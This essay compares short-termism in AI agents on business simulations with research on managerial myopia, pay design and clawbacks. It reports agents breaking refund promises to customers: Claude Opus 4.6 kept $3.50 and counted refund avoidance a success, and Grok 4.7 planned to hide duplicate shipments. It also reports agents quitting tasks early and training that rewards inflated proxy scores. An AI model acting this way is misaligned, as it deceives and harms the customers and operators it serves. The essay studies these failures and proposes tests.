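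In one task, the model had ten units to divide between two totals at each step. Adding to a total earned fewer points as that total grew, and letting the totals diverge brought a penalty. Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing the units fairly evenly. From step 11, it put all ten into the first total in nearly every step. By the last step, this earned it about 0.9 points and brought a penalty of 460. In another task, GPT-4o mini had to keep two quantities near 100 and ended one run with the second about 11,000 too high.

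The models lost points immediately as well as later, so this isn't short-horizon behavior, even though it resembles the pursuit of profit at the expense of everything else. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. If so, a longer history gives a model more of its own mistakes to copy.

Another of their tasks comes closer to testing short-horizon behavior. The models harvested a resource that grew back faster when they left more of it. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and reduced later harvests, although it could see all the earlier results. GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake and took too little.

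Stronger models can also follow a long strategy with very little history. In CEO-Bench, Chen and colleagues cleared the agent's history every simulated week because two open-source harnesses had managed context unreliably in early runs. Claude Fable 5 achieved the best result of any model even though its history was cleared about 70 times. It still had an editable memory file and databases with the company's full records. Claude Opus 4.8 also had a memory file and the databases, but it stopped investing about halfway through.

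Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in commercial harnesses than in this one. Chen and colleagues suspect the cause is the commercial harnesses' built-in instructions, which are meant for software work. The harnesses may also handle memory differently, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

### Stopping before the window is full

Some agents hurry or stop because they expect to run out of space in their context window, which researchers call context anxiety. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its limit. Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, didn't solve the problem. Clearing the window and starting a fresh agent with handoff notes solved it, although this can discard more information than a summary would.

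Anthropic found that its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, had mostly lost the habit, and it stopped using the resets.

*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. The largest version took 4,095 moves. Every solution fit within the models' limits, but some models gave up because they judged the solution too long to write out. Giving up for this reason accounted for 73 percent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures, 11 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 5 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

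Models overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24 percent when they expressed such doubts and underestimated by 19 percent when they didn't. Igbinedion and colleagues think the overestimates lead models to give up. But they asked for the estimates after each attempt, so a model that had already given up may have produced a high number to be consistent with that decision. Extra training on solutions without such doubts cut the problem by more than half.

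Newer models still summarize their context before they need to, and each unnecessary summary is another chance to lose a promise. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) describes agents that decide when to summarize. Claude Opus typically did so when only 16 percent of a 128,000-token budget was in use, but it almost never summarized when instructed to wait until the window was 85 percent full.

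Agents may also do less checking as the window fills. In an example from *LOCA-bench* (2026), a model had to review a store's catalog of more than 200 products but stopped after the first 100.

An agent trying to save context space may skip work whose benefits come late, such as answering complaints or comparing suppliers. It would then look impatient about money, even though its aim was to save space. Claude Opus 5 gave saving tokens as one reason to ignore refund emails, but it was also trying to save money, and it may have meant the cost of tokens rather than the space they take up.

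### Which lapses memory explains

Memory problems best explain cases where an agent acted on a false or missing fact. Qwen3.7-Max stopped adding products to its online shop because it remembered the wrong closing date. In YC-Bench, memory problems probably explain some of the times an agent went back to a bad client, at least where it had made no note of earlier failures.

Forgetting doesn't explain the refund refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 was thinking about its promise to Bonnie when it decided to keep her $3.50, and at the end of the year it listed refund avoidance among its successful strategies. Grok 4.7 likewise recorded its plan to hide duplicate shipments.

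However, notes can also prolong short-sighted behavior. Suppose an agent is nearly out of cash in week two and sensibly decides to refuse refunds. If it writes down the rule but not the reason, it won't have the information it needs to reconsider the rule, and it may still be refusing refunds in month six, when it has plenty of money and is losing good customers.

Forgetting is a less certain explanation for Opus 4.8's unspent football money. The model may have lost its plan after year 10 and worked it out again in year 19, but forgetting can't easily explain why it didn't act right after writing the plan down.

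A tester could check for all three effects by copying a run just before the agent answers a refund request. One copy would continue unchanged. To each of the others, the tester would add one of these: a reminder of the promise, a record of earlier customers who left after a refusal, or a statement that the window has plenty of room. If the agent refuses in the unchanged copy but pays in one of the others, the effect addressed by that addition was responsible. If it refuses in all of them, something else caused the refusal.

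## Short-termism among company managers

Economists explain managers' short-termism, which they call managerial myopia, by what managers gain from good results now. A manager may have a profit forecast to meet, shares to sell soon, or only a year left in the job. Forgetting explains little of it, because companies keep records and employ people who remember old promises.

### Inflated profits that fool nobody

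Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers can act for the short term even when everyone is rational and investors value the company correctly. Many economists used to dismiss worries about short-termism. They reasoned that if investors can see through inflated profits, a manager who sacrifices the future only lowers the share price.

In his model, a company's natural profit has a lasting part, z, which drifts up or down at random, and a temporary part, v, which is one year's luck. Nobody can observe the two separately. The manager can also raise this year's profit by an amount b at the expense of next year's, for example by spending less on looking after clients. The profit that investors see in year t is

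profit(t) = z(t) + v(t) + b(t) − c(b(t−1))

Here c(b) is what the company loses the year after it borrows b from its own future. The first dollar borrowed costs 1 + r dollars, where r is the yearly return that investors require. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager drops the least valuable spending first, so borrowing beyond the first dollar makes the company worth less. Investors can't see b, because money saved on client service looks like an ordinary cut in operating costs.

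Investors use reported profit to predict later profits. When profit is $1 higher than they expected, they raise their forecast for every future year by α dollars, which raises the company's market value by α/r. If k is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the temporary ones, then

α = √(k²/4 + k) − k/2

So α is close to 1 when changes in profit usually last, and close to 0 when they are mostly luck.

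Each year the manager sells a fraction π of their shares at the market price and keeps the rest. The manager borrows until one more dollar brings no further gain:

1 + π·α/r = (1 − π)·c′(b)/(1 + r)

The left side is the extra dollar of profit, plus the higher price for the shares the manager sells. The right side is next year's loss on the shares the manager keeps, where c′(b) is the cost of the last dollar borrowed. Rearranged, this gives

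c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + π·α/r)

Suppose r is 10 percent, the manager sells a tenth of the shares each year, and α is 0.5. Then c′(b) is 1.1/0.9 × 1.5, or 1.83. The manager keeps borrowing until the last dollar borrowed costs $1.83 next year, although the owners would stop at $1.10. This means the manager rejects any hidden investment that would earn less than 83 percent in a year.

To see why investors' good judgment doesn't help, suppose that c(b) = 1.1b + 0.05b², in millions of dollars. The manager then borrows $7.3 million every year and loses $10.8 million the year after, so reported profit is always $3.4 million lower than without borrowing. Investors know this, so they add the $3.4 million back when they estimate natural profit, and they price the shares correctly.

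If the manager stops borrowing for a year, the company gives up $7.3 million this year and avoids a loss of $10.8 million next year, which makes it $2.4 million better off in today's money. But investors expected the usual borrowing, so they mistake the missing $7.3 million for a fall in natural profit and value the company at $37 million less. A manager who owns 1 percent of the shares gets $73,000 less profit this year and $37,000 less for the shares sold, but $88,000 more next year after discounting, for a net loss of $22,000.

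Everyone would be better off if the manager never borrowed and investors never expected it. But this can't last, because a manager whose investors expected no borrowing would gain even more from borrowing. Things other than selling shares can also put a manager in this position. Stein explains that π can also stand for the chance of a takeover at the current price, or for the company's need to raise money by issuing shares.

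The model predicts that managers will cut spending that investors can't easily see, such as client service, before they cut spending on a new factory. It also predicts less short-termism at start-ups, whose current profits reveal little about their future. If α is zero in the example, the last dollar borrowed costs $1.22 instead of $1.83.

Stein describes one company that seems to fit. Analog Devices, a semiconductor maker, began in 1980 to invest in small technology firms, whose losses didn't count against its reported profit. In 1985 a new accounting rule required it to count those losses. Its investment in such firms fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986, while its own research budget kept growing faster than sales. The company may have invested less in outside firms because they no longer had an accounting advantage over in-house research.

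Stein's model can't explain how agents in Vending-Bench 2 treat customers, because the agents face no investors and only their final balance counts. The model has a closer parallel in training. Suppose a developer knows that an AI inflates an early measure, such as customers' immediate ratings, and subtracts the expected inflation from every score. Group-based training uses only the differences between attempts' scores, so subtracting the same amount from each changes nothing. Training still reinforces the attempt with the most inflation most strongly, even though the developer expected the inflation.

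The parallel is incomplete because Stein's manager foresees how investors will react and chooses accordingly. A model in training doesn't need this foresight, because the procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely without it. The trained behavior may also continue after the reward is gone, whereas the manager has no reason to inflate profits once nobody is watching the share price.

### Profit forecasts

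Managers readily admit to short-termism. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more, and 78 percent said they would give up economic value to keep profits smooth from one period to the next. *The Theory and Practice of Myopic Management* (Mizik, 2010) reports from the same survey that, if they were about to miss a quarterly profit target, 80 percent of executives would cut spending on areas such as advertising and research, 55 percent would delay a new project even if that sacrificed some value, and 39 percent would give customers incentives to buy sooner.

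These answers are about hypothetical cases. In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) studied what about 1,500 US public companies did from 1990 to 2018. Analysts publish forecasts of each company's profit, and far more companies land just above the forecast than just below it. Terry compared the two groups, allowing for lasting differences between companies and for good and bad years.

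| Outcome | Companies just meeting the forecast, compared with those just missing it |
|---|---|
| Growth in research spending | 4.4 points lower |
| Growth in selling and administrative spending, including advertising | 3.5 points lower |
| Growth in spending on buildings and equipment | 2.0 points lower, which could be chance |
| Growth in patents over the next four years | 23 points lower |
| Pay of chief executives and finance chiefs | 3.6 percent higher |
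| Their chance of leaving in the following year | 2.8 points lower |

Accounting rules help explain the pattern. US companies have to subtract spending on research and advertising from profit immediately, but they spread the cost of a building over many years. Cutting research by $1 million therefore raises this year's profit by much more than cutting construction by the same amount. The fall in patents suggests that companies did less research and hadn't just relabeled it.

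Terry warns that the comparison isn't causal. A cut does less harm to companies with better prospects, so they may be overrepresented among those that just reach the forecast. The comparison also can't show whether the canceled research would have been worthwhile.

Mizik's study comes closer to measuring the long-run damage. It covers 6,642 US companies from 1986 to 2005. Mizik used each company's history to predict its profit and its spending on marketing and research, and counted the company as potentially myopic in any year when profit was higher than predicted and both kinds of spending were lower. 20.7 percent of the observations met this test.

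In the year of the cuts, investors rewarded these companies about as well as others whose profits had beaten the prediction. Four years later, the total risk-adjusted returns of the companies that had cut were 27 to 34 percent lower than those of the others, depending on the measure. The companies that had cut also started 24 to 27 percent ahead of companies with disappointing profits but finished 8 to 12 percent behind them.

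Matching each company with a similar one gives a smaller gap, with the potentially myopic companies lagging others with good profits by 13.5 percent over the four years after the cuts. Mizik also can't observe why a manager cut spending. A manager who correctly expects weak demand may have good reasons to cut marketing and research, and the shares will still do badly later.

Mizik also found that inflating profits by cutting spending did more lasting harm than inflating them through accounting choices. Yet Graham and colleagues found that executives would rather take actions that may damage the business, such as cutting spending, than use accounting choices that the rules allow.

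It is unclear whether investors notice such cuts when they happen. Institutional Investor's *New Evidence Shows That Investors See Through Short-Termism* describes a study by Yixing Tong and Feida Zhang of about 2,700 US companies between 1972 and 2008. Shares in companies that had avoided a loss by cutting research returned less than shares in companies that reported a loss they could have avoided that way. Tong and Zhang's paper, *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, also cites a British study in which share prices responded less to profit increases that probably came from research cuts.

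Managers may still make the cuts for the reason Stein gives, even if investors notice. But if investors notice only years later, as Mizik found, managers can fool them for a while. Stein's model doesn't allow for this, because its investors are right on average from the start.

The closest company parallel to an agent that refuses refunds is a company that raises prices to increase its profit margin now, but has fewer customers later. Errico, Lavia and Pollio studied companies facing this tradeoff and found that margins over cost grew 0.8 percentage points faster at those that just met analysts' forecasts than at those that just missed. The difference came from higher prices rather than lower costs.

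The matching cause in agents is training on an early proxy for the final result. But a profit forecast is a threshold, so managers gain most from cutting spending when profits are close to it and have little reason to cut when profits are far above or below it. Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench set no such target partway through, so Claude Opus 4.7 had no forecast to meet when it cut spending at its software company.

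When an agent tracks its cash, every investment immediately reduces the balance, even equipment that a company could write off over ten years. Such an agent may neglect more kinds of investment than a manager who tracks reported profit.

### Shares about to vest

Companies pay executives partly in shares that vest, or become free to sell, only after several years. A chief executive with many shares about to vest has a reason to want a high share price that quarter. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) uses the timing of vesting to separate the effect of pay from other influences. The number of shares that vest in a quarter depends mostly on grants the board made years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect the company's current opportunities.

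The study covered 26,724 quarters of individual chief executives' tenure, with pay data from 2006 to 2010. When the value of vesting shares was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) higher, investment growth was lower by the equivalent of 0.2 percent of the company's assets a year. That is 11 percent of average investment, or $1.8 million a year at the median company. The executives also sold about $140,000 more in shares that quarter. Companies were more likely to announce good profit news in such quarters, and chief executives tended to sell right after the announcements.

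Executives' unvested shares help explain why these cuts are small. No shares vested in 62 percent of quarters. In the other quarters, an average of about $2.1 million in shares vested, while executives held an average of $5.7 million in shares that hadn't vested. If a cut raised the share price by 5 percent on the day an executive sold the newly vested shares, the executive would gain about $100,000. But if the same cut later left the shares worth 2 percent less than they would have been, the executive would lose about $113,000 on the unvested ones. A selfish executive with average holdings would therefore avoid any cut that does much lasting harm.

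Edmans and colleagues considered two other explanations for their result. Boards might time grants to vest when good projects are running out, but the result held when the researchers used only grants at least two years old. Executives might instead have been cutting waste, but then other costs should have fallen too, and they didn't. The evidence is indirect because nobody can observe what the canceled projects would have earned. In *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, Edmans (2019) acknowledges that it is difficult to show that actions caused by executives' pay erode long-term value.

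A change in US accounting rules provided a second test with larger effects. Starting in 2005 or 2006, companies had to deduct the cost of existing unvested stock options from their profits. They could avoid the charge by letting the options vest immediately, and 723 companies did. This removed 78 percent of the incentives that their chief executives had from unvested shares and options.

The date the rule took effect depended on when a company's financial year ended. Companies whose year ended between June and December mostly let options vest early in 2005, and the rest mostly did so in 2006, though the two groups were otherwise alike. Ladika and Sautner found in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* that each group cut investment in the year it was more likely to let options vest early, by $14 million at the median company. Profits and share prices then rose for a time, and over the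 next year the chief executives exercised 65 percent more options and sold most of the shares they got.

The timing was close to random, but boards chose whether to let the options vest. A board that changes its executives' pay to avoid an accounting charge probably already cares a great deal about reported profit, so the effect might be smaller at other companies.

The date when a chief executive's equity vests resembles the end of a training episode, since what happens afterwards counts for less or not at all. But the chief executive knows the date and can cut investment in one quarter and restore it in the next. An agent that learned from short episodes to take early gains may not be working towards any date, so the habit should appear all year. A chief executive also has personal reasons to sell shares, such as a tax bill or too much wealth in one company. An agent has no personal use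 for money, and any balance it holds belongs to its operator.

Simulations could settle whether managers cut investment because a date is near or because opportunities are bad, which company data leave open. A tester could run CEO-Bench with half of the score based on cash at the end of day 500 and half on cash at an earlier date, chosen at random for each run and announced at the start. If agents cut product development just before the earlier date and increase it again afterwards, they are responding to the date as chief executives do, since a random date would coincide with bad opportunities only by chance. The tester could also replay the run without the cuts to measure what they cost, which nobody can do with a real company.

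### Managers about to leave

A manager close to retirement will leave before a long project pays off. In 1991, Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan reported that chief executives in research-intensive industries spent less on research during their final years in office. The reductions were smaller when the executive owned more of the company's shares.

Later studies had different results. Kevin Murphy and Jerold Zimmerman examined departures among large US companies from 1971 to 1989 and found that outgoing chief executives did not reduce research in their last years. They attributed most of the changes around a departure to poor performance, which can lead to both lower spending and a new chief executive. In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, Robert Gibbons and Murphy found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in executives' final years, contrary to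 their hypothesis that bonuses based on profit would make executives cut investment before leaving.

Even if research spending does fall before a manager retires, the manager might not be acting selfishly. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that companies publish their research spending, so a manager can't easily hide a cut from shareholders. It also cites evidence that boards adjust executives' pay near retirement to prevent such cuts, and suggests that any cuts may protect shareholders' wealth.

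End dates may matter more when a contract fixes them. In research reported by strategy+business, chief executives with fixed-term contracts invested much more at the start of their term than near its end, while those without a fixed term invested less throughout. Boards may offer fixed terms to executives they already expect to invest heavily, so the contract may not cause the difference between the two groups.

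Small online sellers are a closer match for a vending business than chief executives, because they depend on customers rather than a share price. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010) followed sellers on eBay, where buyers leave public feedback. A seller's sales grew by 5 percent a week before the first negative comment and shrank by 8 percent a week after it. Sellers also received more negative feedback just before leaving the site than their lifetime average.

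Some of these sellers may have stopped caring about buyers because they planned to leave. Others may have left because of bad feedback, since Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave. The abrupt change in sales growth is stronger evidence that reputation matters to sellers who stay.

The equivalent cause of short-termism in agents is a task's fixed end date, and some agents respond to it more predictably than chief executives respond to retirement. Claude Fable 5 cut back at both its football club and its software company as the end approached, which was right under the objective it had been given. Retiring chief executives have more reasons to keep investing. Many still own shares after they leave, some hope for seats on other boards, and most would prefer not to hand over a company in decline. An agent whose run ends on day 365 has none of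 these reasons unless its operator gives it one.

Claude Opus 5 paid almost no refunds all year, so it resembles a seller who cheats from the first day more than one who starts cheating when about to leave.

### How much it matters overall

The studies above show that some managers respond to short-term incentives, but economists still disagree about whether this harms the economy much. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist (2015) compared similar public and private companies in the United States, assuming that private owners put less pressure on managers for quick results. The public companies invested substantially less and responded less to new opportunities. The difference was larger in industries where share prices react strongly to profit news, as Stein's model predicts.

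Public and private companies differ in many other ways, and Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion using US corporate tax returns. They found that public companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research. Companies also shifted their investment toward research after listing on the stock market and away from it after going private.

Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubts that US companies are too focused on the short term. He argues that critics have made this complaint since about 1980, so the damage should have appeared by now, but profits have stayed high. If public companies were neglecting long-term projects, funds that invest in young companies should have earned exceptional returns by taking them up, and over long periods they haven't. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, adds that corporate research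 spending has grown and that investors have placed very high values on companies like Amazon, which spent heavily for years before making much profit.

Stein had already answered an earlier version of the argument about Amazon. Investors don't judge a young company mainly by its current profit, so its managers have little to gain by inflating that profit. Investors' patience with young companies therefore doesn't tell us how they treat mature ones. Stein also explained why share prices can rise when a company announces new investment, even if managers invest too little. In the example above, managers accept only hidden projects that earn more than 83 percent, so it is very good news for investors when a company reveals that it has found one.

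Terry's estimates suggest that both sides may be partly right. In his model, managers enjoy running large research programs and behave as if each dollar of research cost them only about 91 cents. Left alone, they would spend too much. Boards respond by letting managers suffer when profit falls below analysts' forecasts. In the simplest version of the model, the best penalty for the owners satisfies

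penalty × f(0) = private benefit

Here f(0) measures how much one more dollar of research raises the chance of missing the forecast. The penalty then exactly cancels the manager's urge to overspend. In the full version, managers also know things that analysts don't, so they time some cuts to reach the forecast, which wastes good projects. Even so, Terry estimates that the pressure raises the value of the average company by about 1 percent.

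Society loses because other companies would have learned from the canceled research. Terry estimates that this lowers economic growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and people's welfare by about 1 percent. Over 40 years, the slower growth would leave the economy about 2 percent smaller than it would otherwise be. Kaplan's test could easily miss a loss of that size, and this model predicts high profits. But the estimate depends on the assumption that managers would otherwise spend too much on research. If most of them wouldn't, the same pressure would also hurt the owners.

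The result can also depend on the kind of investment managers neglect. In the model by Errico and colleagues, companies raise prices and lose customers, but people end up about 1.2 percent better off because their income from higher profits outweighs the higher prices.

Pressure for early results might have raised the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash, which invested too much and was still building facilities for its football club in year 19 of 20. The same pressure would probably have hurt Fable 5, whose early investments in its software company paid off only later.

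### Careers, savings and memory

Managers' concern for their future careers can encourage or restrain short-termism. Terry found that managers who miss a forecast tend to be paid less and are more likely to lose their jobs, and someone else is usually ready to replace them. But a manager who ruins a company may struggle to find another job. Edmans and colleagues found that vesting shares had less effect on investment when the chief executive was young and so had more of a career to lose.

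Agents usually have neither the fear nor the restraint. A model that ends one simulated year with angry customers starts the next with a clean record and loses no savings. The version of the Arena prompt that threatened to shut down low earners came closest to a manager's risk of losing a job.

Developers can also spread short-termism more widely than a board can, because a chief executive's pay contract affects only one company. If training teaches a model to take early gains, every business that uses the model may get an agent with the same habit, including businesses that never set an early target.

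Failing to look ahead when choosing one step at a time, and forgetting, are two suggested causes of short-termism in agents that have no close counterpart in this research. The executives in the survey said they would knowingly give up value, and Stein's manager knows exactly what next year's loss will be. Qwen3.7-Max, by contrast, stopped adding products to its shop because it misremembered the closing date. Deferring its rewards, as shares that vest later do for managers, would not have corrected that error.

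## Pay and reporting rules meant to lengthen managers' horizons

Reducing what managers gain from knowingly giving up long-term value should make them do it less often. Boards have tried delaying managers' pay, reserving the right to take it back, and basing it on other measures as well as profit. Regulators have changed how often companies must report their results.

### An account that outlasts the job

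A company can make its chief executive wait longer for shares to vest, but the executive may still retire before the damage from a spending cut appears. Shares that have lost most of their value also give an executive less reason to work hard.

*Dynamic CEO Compensation* (Edmans, Gabaix and colleagues, 2012) proposes a "dynamic incentive account" to deal with both problems. The company puts the chief executive's expected future pay into an account as a mix of company shares and cash, and trades one for the other whenever the share price moves. It releases a set fraction of the account each year, and continues to do so for some time after the executive leaves.

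The trading keeps the executive's reward for effort large enough to make the effort worthwhile. In the paper's example, a chief executive paid $10 million can take a week's holiday or spend the week on a project that would raise the company's value by 10 percent. The holiday is worth 6 percent of the executive's pay, or $600,000. If the executive holds $6 million in shares and $4 million in cash, the project raises the value of the shares by $600,000, which is just enough to make up for the missed holiday.

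If the share price then halves, the shares are worth $3 million and the package $7 million. The holiday is now worth $420,000, but the project would add only $300,000 to the value of the shares. The company therefore uses $1.2 million of the cash in the executive's account to buy more shares, which brings them to $4.2 million. The executive pays for these extra shares, whereas boards sometimes restore incentives after a fall by giving executives better terms on their stock options, which rewards failure.

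The slow release deters short-termism. The table follows one of the paper's examples. An executive works for three years and draws pay over five, the account holds $10 million, there is no interest or discounting, and the share price stays flat. The fraction of the account held in shares rises during the first three years because fewer years of pay remain to reward the executive's work.

| Year | In the account | Of which in shares | Released at the end of the year |
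|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 2 | $8 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 3 (last year in the job) | $6 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| 4 | $4 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| 5 | $2 million | None | $2 million |

Suppose that in year 3 the executive can make a cut that raises the share price by 5 percent that year and lowers it by 10 percent the next. The cut adds $100,000 to the $2 million in shares. If the account held only cash after year 3, the executive would keep that gain. With $1 million still in shares in year 4, the executive loses $100,000, which cancels the gain and leaves no reason to make the cut. In year 1 or 2, the executive would gain $100,000 from the same cut and lose $200,000 the following year.

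The right amount for year 4 depends on how far the share price falls after the executive inflates it. If a 5 percent rise led to a fall of only 5.6 percent, the account would need $1.8 million in shares that year. The amount also depends on how long the damage takes to appear. The executive can sell everything after year 4 only because the damage here appears within a year. If it took three years, the executive would have to hold shares for three years after leaving.

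Companies already use parts of this design. When Stanley O'Neal left the investment bank Merrill Lynch, his severance agreement let his restricted shares keep vesting on their original schedule. Other executives could sell much sooner. Angelo Mozilo, who ran the mortgage lender Countrywide, sold more than $100 million of its shares before the company collapsed.

Executives and boards can also weaken the effect of deferred pay. Some companies release shares early when returns have been high, which gives executives a reason to inflate the price and sell. Edmans and colleagues propose holding the pay in an account where a high share price lets the company turn some of the shares into cash, but the cash stays in the account in case the price falls back. Executives may also save privately to protect themselves against swings in their pay, which makes them care less about results. The design counters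 this by making pay grow over time, which reduces their need to save. A board can still change the terms, as some US companies did when they let options vest early to avoid an accounting charge.

### Close votes on long-term pay

Companies that choose long-term pay may already be doing well, so simply comparing them with other companies proves little. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, avoided this problem by studying close votes. Between 1997 and 2012, shareholders of large US companies voted on 808 proposals for more long-term pay, such as shares that executives can't sell for several years. Most proposals failed by a wide margin, but 65 came within five percentage points of the passing threshold. One at the telecommunications equipment maker Lucent Technologies passed with 50.1 percent.

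Whether such a proposal gets 50.1 or 49.9 percent of the vote is largely chance, so companies where one narrowly passed should otherwise be similar to those where one narrowly failed. Flammer and Bansal found no significant differences between the two groups in size, profits, pay or research spending before the votes.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of narrowly passing |
|---|---|
| Share price on the day of the vote | 1.14 percent higher |
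| Chief executive's long-term pay, two to four years later | About 37 percent higher |
| Research spending, two to four years later | Higher by 0.4 percent of assets |
| Return on assets, two to four years later | 0.9 points higher |
| Profit margin, two to four years later | 1.9 points higher |
| Sales growth, two to four years later | 3.9 points higher |

Profitability and sales growth were slightly lower in the year of the vote, though that could be chance. One would expect this if managers had begun to invest in projects that cost money first and pay off later. Few chief executives left after the votes, so the same people seem to have acted differently.

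At the median company in the sample, worth about $14 billion, a rise of 1.14 percent is about $160 million. The data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from roughly 0.4 to 1.9 percent. Boards didn't have to carry out the proposals, so the effect of long-term pay itself could be larger. But a narrow win also shows that shareholders are willing to overrule management, and investors may have welcomed that regardless of what the proposal was about. The companies were much larger than most public companies, so the results may not hold for smaller ones.

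Flammer and Bansal used outside ratings of how companies treat employees, customers, the environment and society. After a proposal for long-term pay passed, the ratings for employees and the environment clearly improved, but the rating for customers hardly moved. Flammer and Bansal had expected little change for customers, because they think managers attend to paying customers whatever their horizon. Companies that raise prices to meet a profit forecast and lose customers later are evidence against that view.

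### What waiting costs

An executive whose pay depends on the share price for longer bears more risk, and will ask for more pay in return. Much of that risk is unrelated to the executive's work. Suppose good management adds 5 percent to a company's value, while luck moves its shares by about 20 percent in a typical year. If luck in one year is unrelated to luck in the next, it typically moves the shares by about 45 percent over five years, while management still adds only 5 percent. Luck therefore affects the payment more when the executive waits five years instead of one, and the executive learns less from the payment about which decisions were good.

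Boards can remove some of the luck by subtracting the industry's average return from the company's, and the design of Edmans and colleagues allows this. The adjustment can't remove luck that affects only one company.

Impatient executives cost more to restrain. Suppose an executive can add 95 cents to the company's value today for each dollar it loses next year, and values a dollar next year at 90 cents. The executive then gains by inflating the share price, unless next year's pay depends more on the shares than this year's does. In a version of the model with no retirement date, the fraction of the account in shares has to grow by about 5.6 percent a year, which makes it 63 percent larger in the tenth year than in the first. An executive who valued next year's dollar at 96 cents would need no such increase.

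Edmans and colleagues also show that a longer wait before selling shares isn't always better, citing other models in which executives who can sell some shares early are more willing to take on risky projects that are good for the company. Flammer and Bansal warn against dropping short-term rewards, because managers without them may do too little now.

### Taking pay back

A clawback lets a company pay executives early and recover the money if the results turn out to be false. Edmans and colleagues prefer that companies release pay slowly, because the company then still holds the money when false results are discovered, and the board doesn't have to decide to recover it.

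The larger weakness of clawbacks is that most apply only to inaccurate accounts. Suppose an executive's bonus is 1 percent of profit, and the company reports $100 million. If it later corrects that figure to $80 million, the executive has to return $200,000. If the executive instead added that $20 million by canceling research, the accounts are accurate and the executive keeps the bonus.

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, tested whether clawbacks lead managers to switch from one method of managing earnings to the other. Among industrial companies in a broad US share index, the number with clawbacks rose from 19 in 2005 to 444 in 2009, before any general law required clawbacks. The study paired 236 of these companies with similar ones that had no clawback and compared how the two groups changed.

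When companies with clawbacks used accounting estimates to raise profit, they raised it by less than before. The drop was 2.0 percent of assets, relative to companies without clawbacks. But their spending on research, advertising and administration also fell, by 2.4 percent of assets after allowing for sales. Of the companies with clawbacks, 58 percent moved from accounting methods to real ones, such as cutting spending, compared with 30 percent of the others. Total manipulation didn't fall, and may have risen slightly.

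The shift occurred mainly at fast-growing companies and those whose investors traded often, where managers face the most pressure to meet forecasts. Companies that used more real methods initially had better profits and share returns, but these gains had disappeared after three years. Since Mizik found that spending cuts do more lasting harm than accounting choices, these companies may have ended up worse off than if their managers had kept adjusting the accounts.

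The companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so they may have differed from the companies they were matched with in ways the matching did not account for. A board might adopt a clawback because it is already worried about profits. Many adopted clawbacks around the 2008 recession, when companies were cutting spending anyway, but the recession affected both groups.

Congress ordered compulsory clawbacks of executive pay in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, adopted the rule in October 2022, and listed companies had to have a policy by December 2023. When a company corrects a significant error in its accounts, it must recover any performance pay from the previous three years that its executives would not have earned on the correct figures. The rule covers pay linked to the share price as well as to profit, and it applies even if the executives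 did nothing wrong. Because it applies only after an accounting error, it does not recover pay that executives earned by cutting useful research.

### Work that nobody measures

Boards can also reward several results at once, such as profit, product quality and customer satisfaction. This makes pay depend less on one narrow proxy, but it still leaves out any work that the extra measures don't capture. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why, when some work goes unmeasured, a company may do best to weaken the reward for the work it can measure.

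Suppose a manager divides the week between sales, which the owners can measure, and looking after existing customers, which they can't. A bonus for sales makes the manager work harder on sales and spend less time on customers. In a simple version of the model, the best bonus for each extra hour's worth of sales is

bonus = (S − k × H) / (1 + risk)

S is what one more hour on sales earns the owners, H is what one more hour on existing customers earns them, and k is the number of hours the manager takes from customers for each extra hour on sales. The risk term is larger when sales depend more on luck and when the manager dislikes risk more.

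In a simple example that ignores risk, an hour on sales earns the owners $40 and an hour on customers earns them $60. If selling took no time away from customers, the best sales bonus would be the full $40 an hour. If each extra hour on sales takes half an hour from customers, the best bonus is only $10. If it takes 40 minutes or more, the owners do best to pay no sales bonus.

The argument depends on managers doing some unmeasured work without a bonus, because they enjoy it or think it is part of the job. A manager who would spend no time on existing customers anyway can't spend less because of a strong sales bonus, so the bonus does no further harm. The case for weak incentives is therefore strongest where managers are conscientious.

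If the owners find a good measure of customer care, they can reward both kinds of work and raise the sales bonus. If they can't, Holmström and Milgrom suggest dividing the work so that one employee does the measurable tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a salary.

Adding measures can fail when supervisors decide how much each one counts. Christopher Ittner, David Larcker and Marshall Meyer (2003) studied a large financial services company that judged its branch managers on financial and other results. Supervisors gave most of the weight to the financial results and ignored some measures that predicted later performance. Many branch managers complained of favoritism, and the company eventually replaced the system with bonuses based on revenue.

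### Quarterly and half-yearly reports

Less frequent reporting is supposed to relieve the pressure of profit forecasts. Suppose a company spends $1 million on advertising in February and earns $1.5 million from it in May. The campaign lowers first-quarter profit by $1 million but raises half-year profit by $500,000. A manager who cares about the next report would cancel it under quarterly reporting and approve it under half-yearly reporting. The change makes no such difference for a research project that pays off in three years, because the next report shows only the cost either way.

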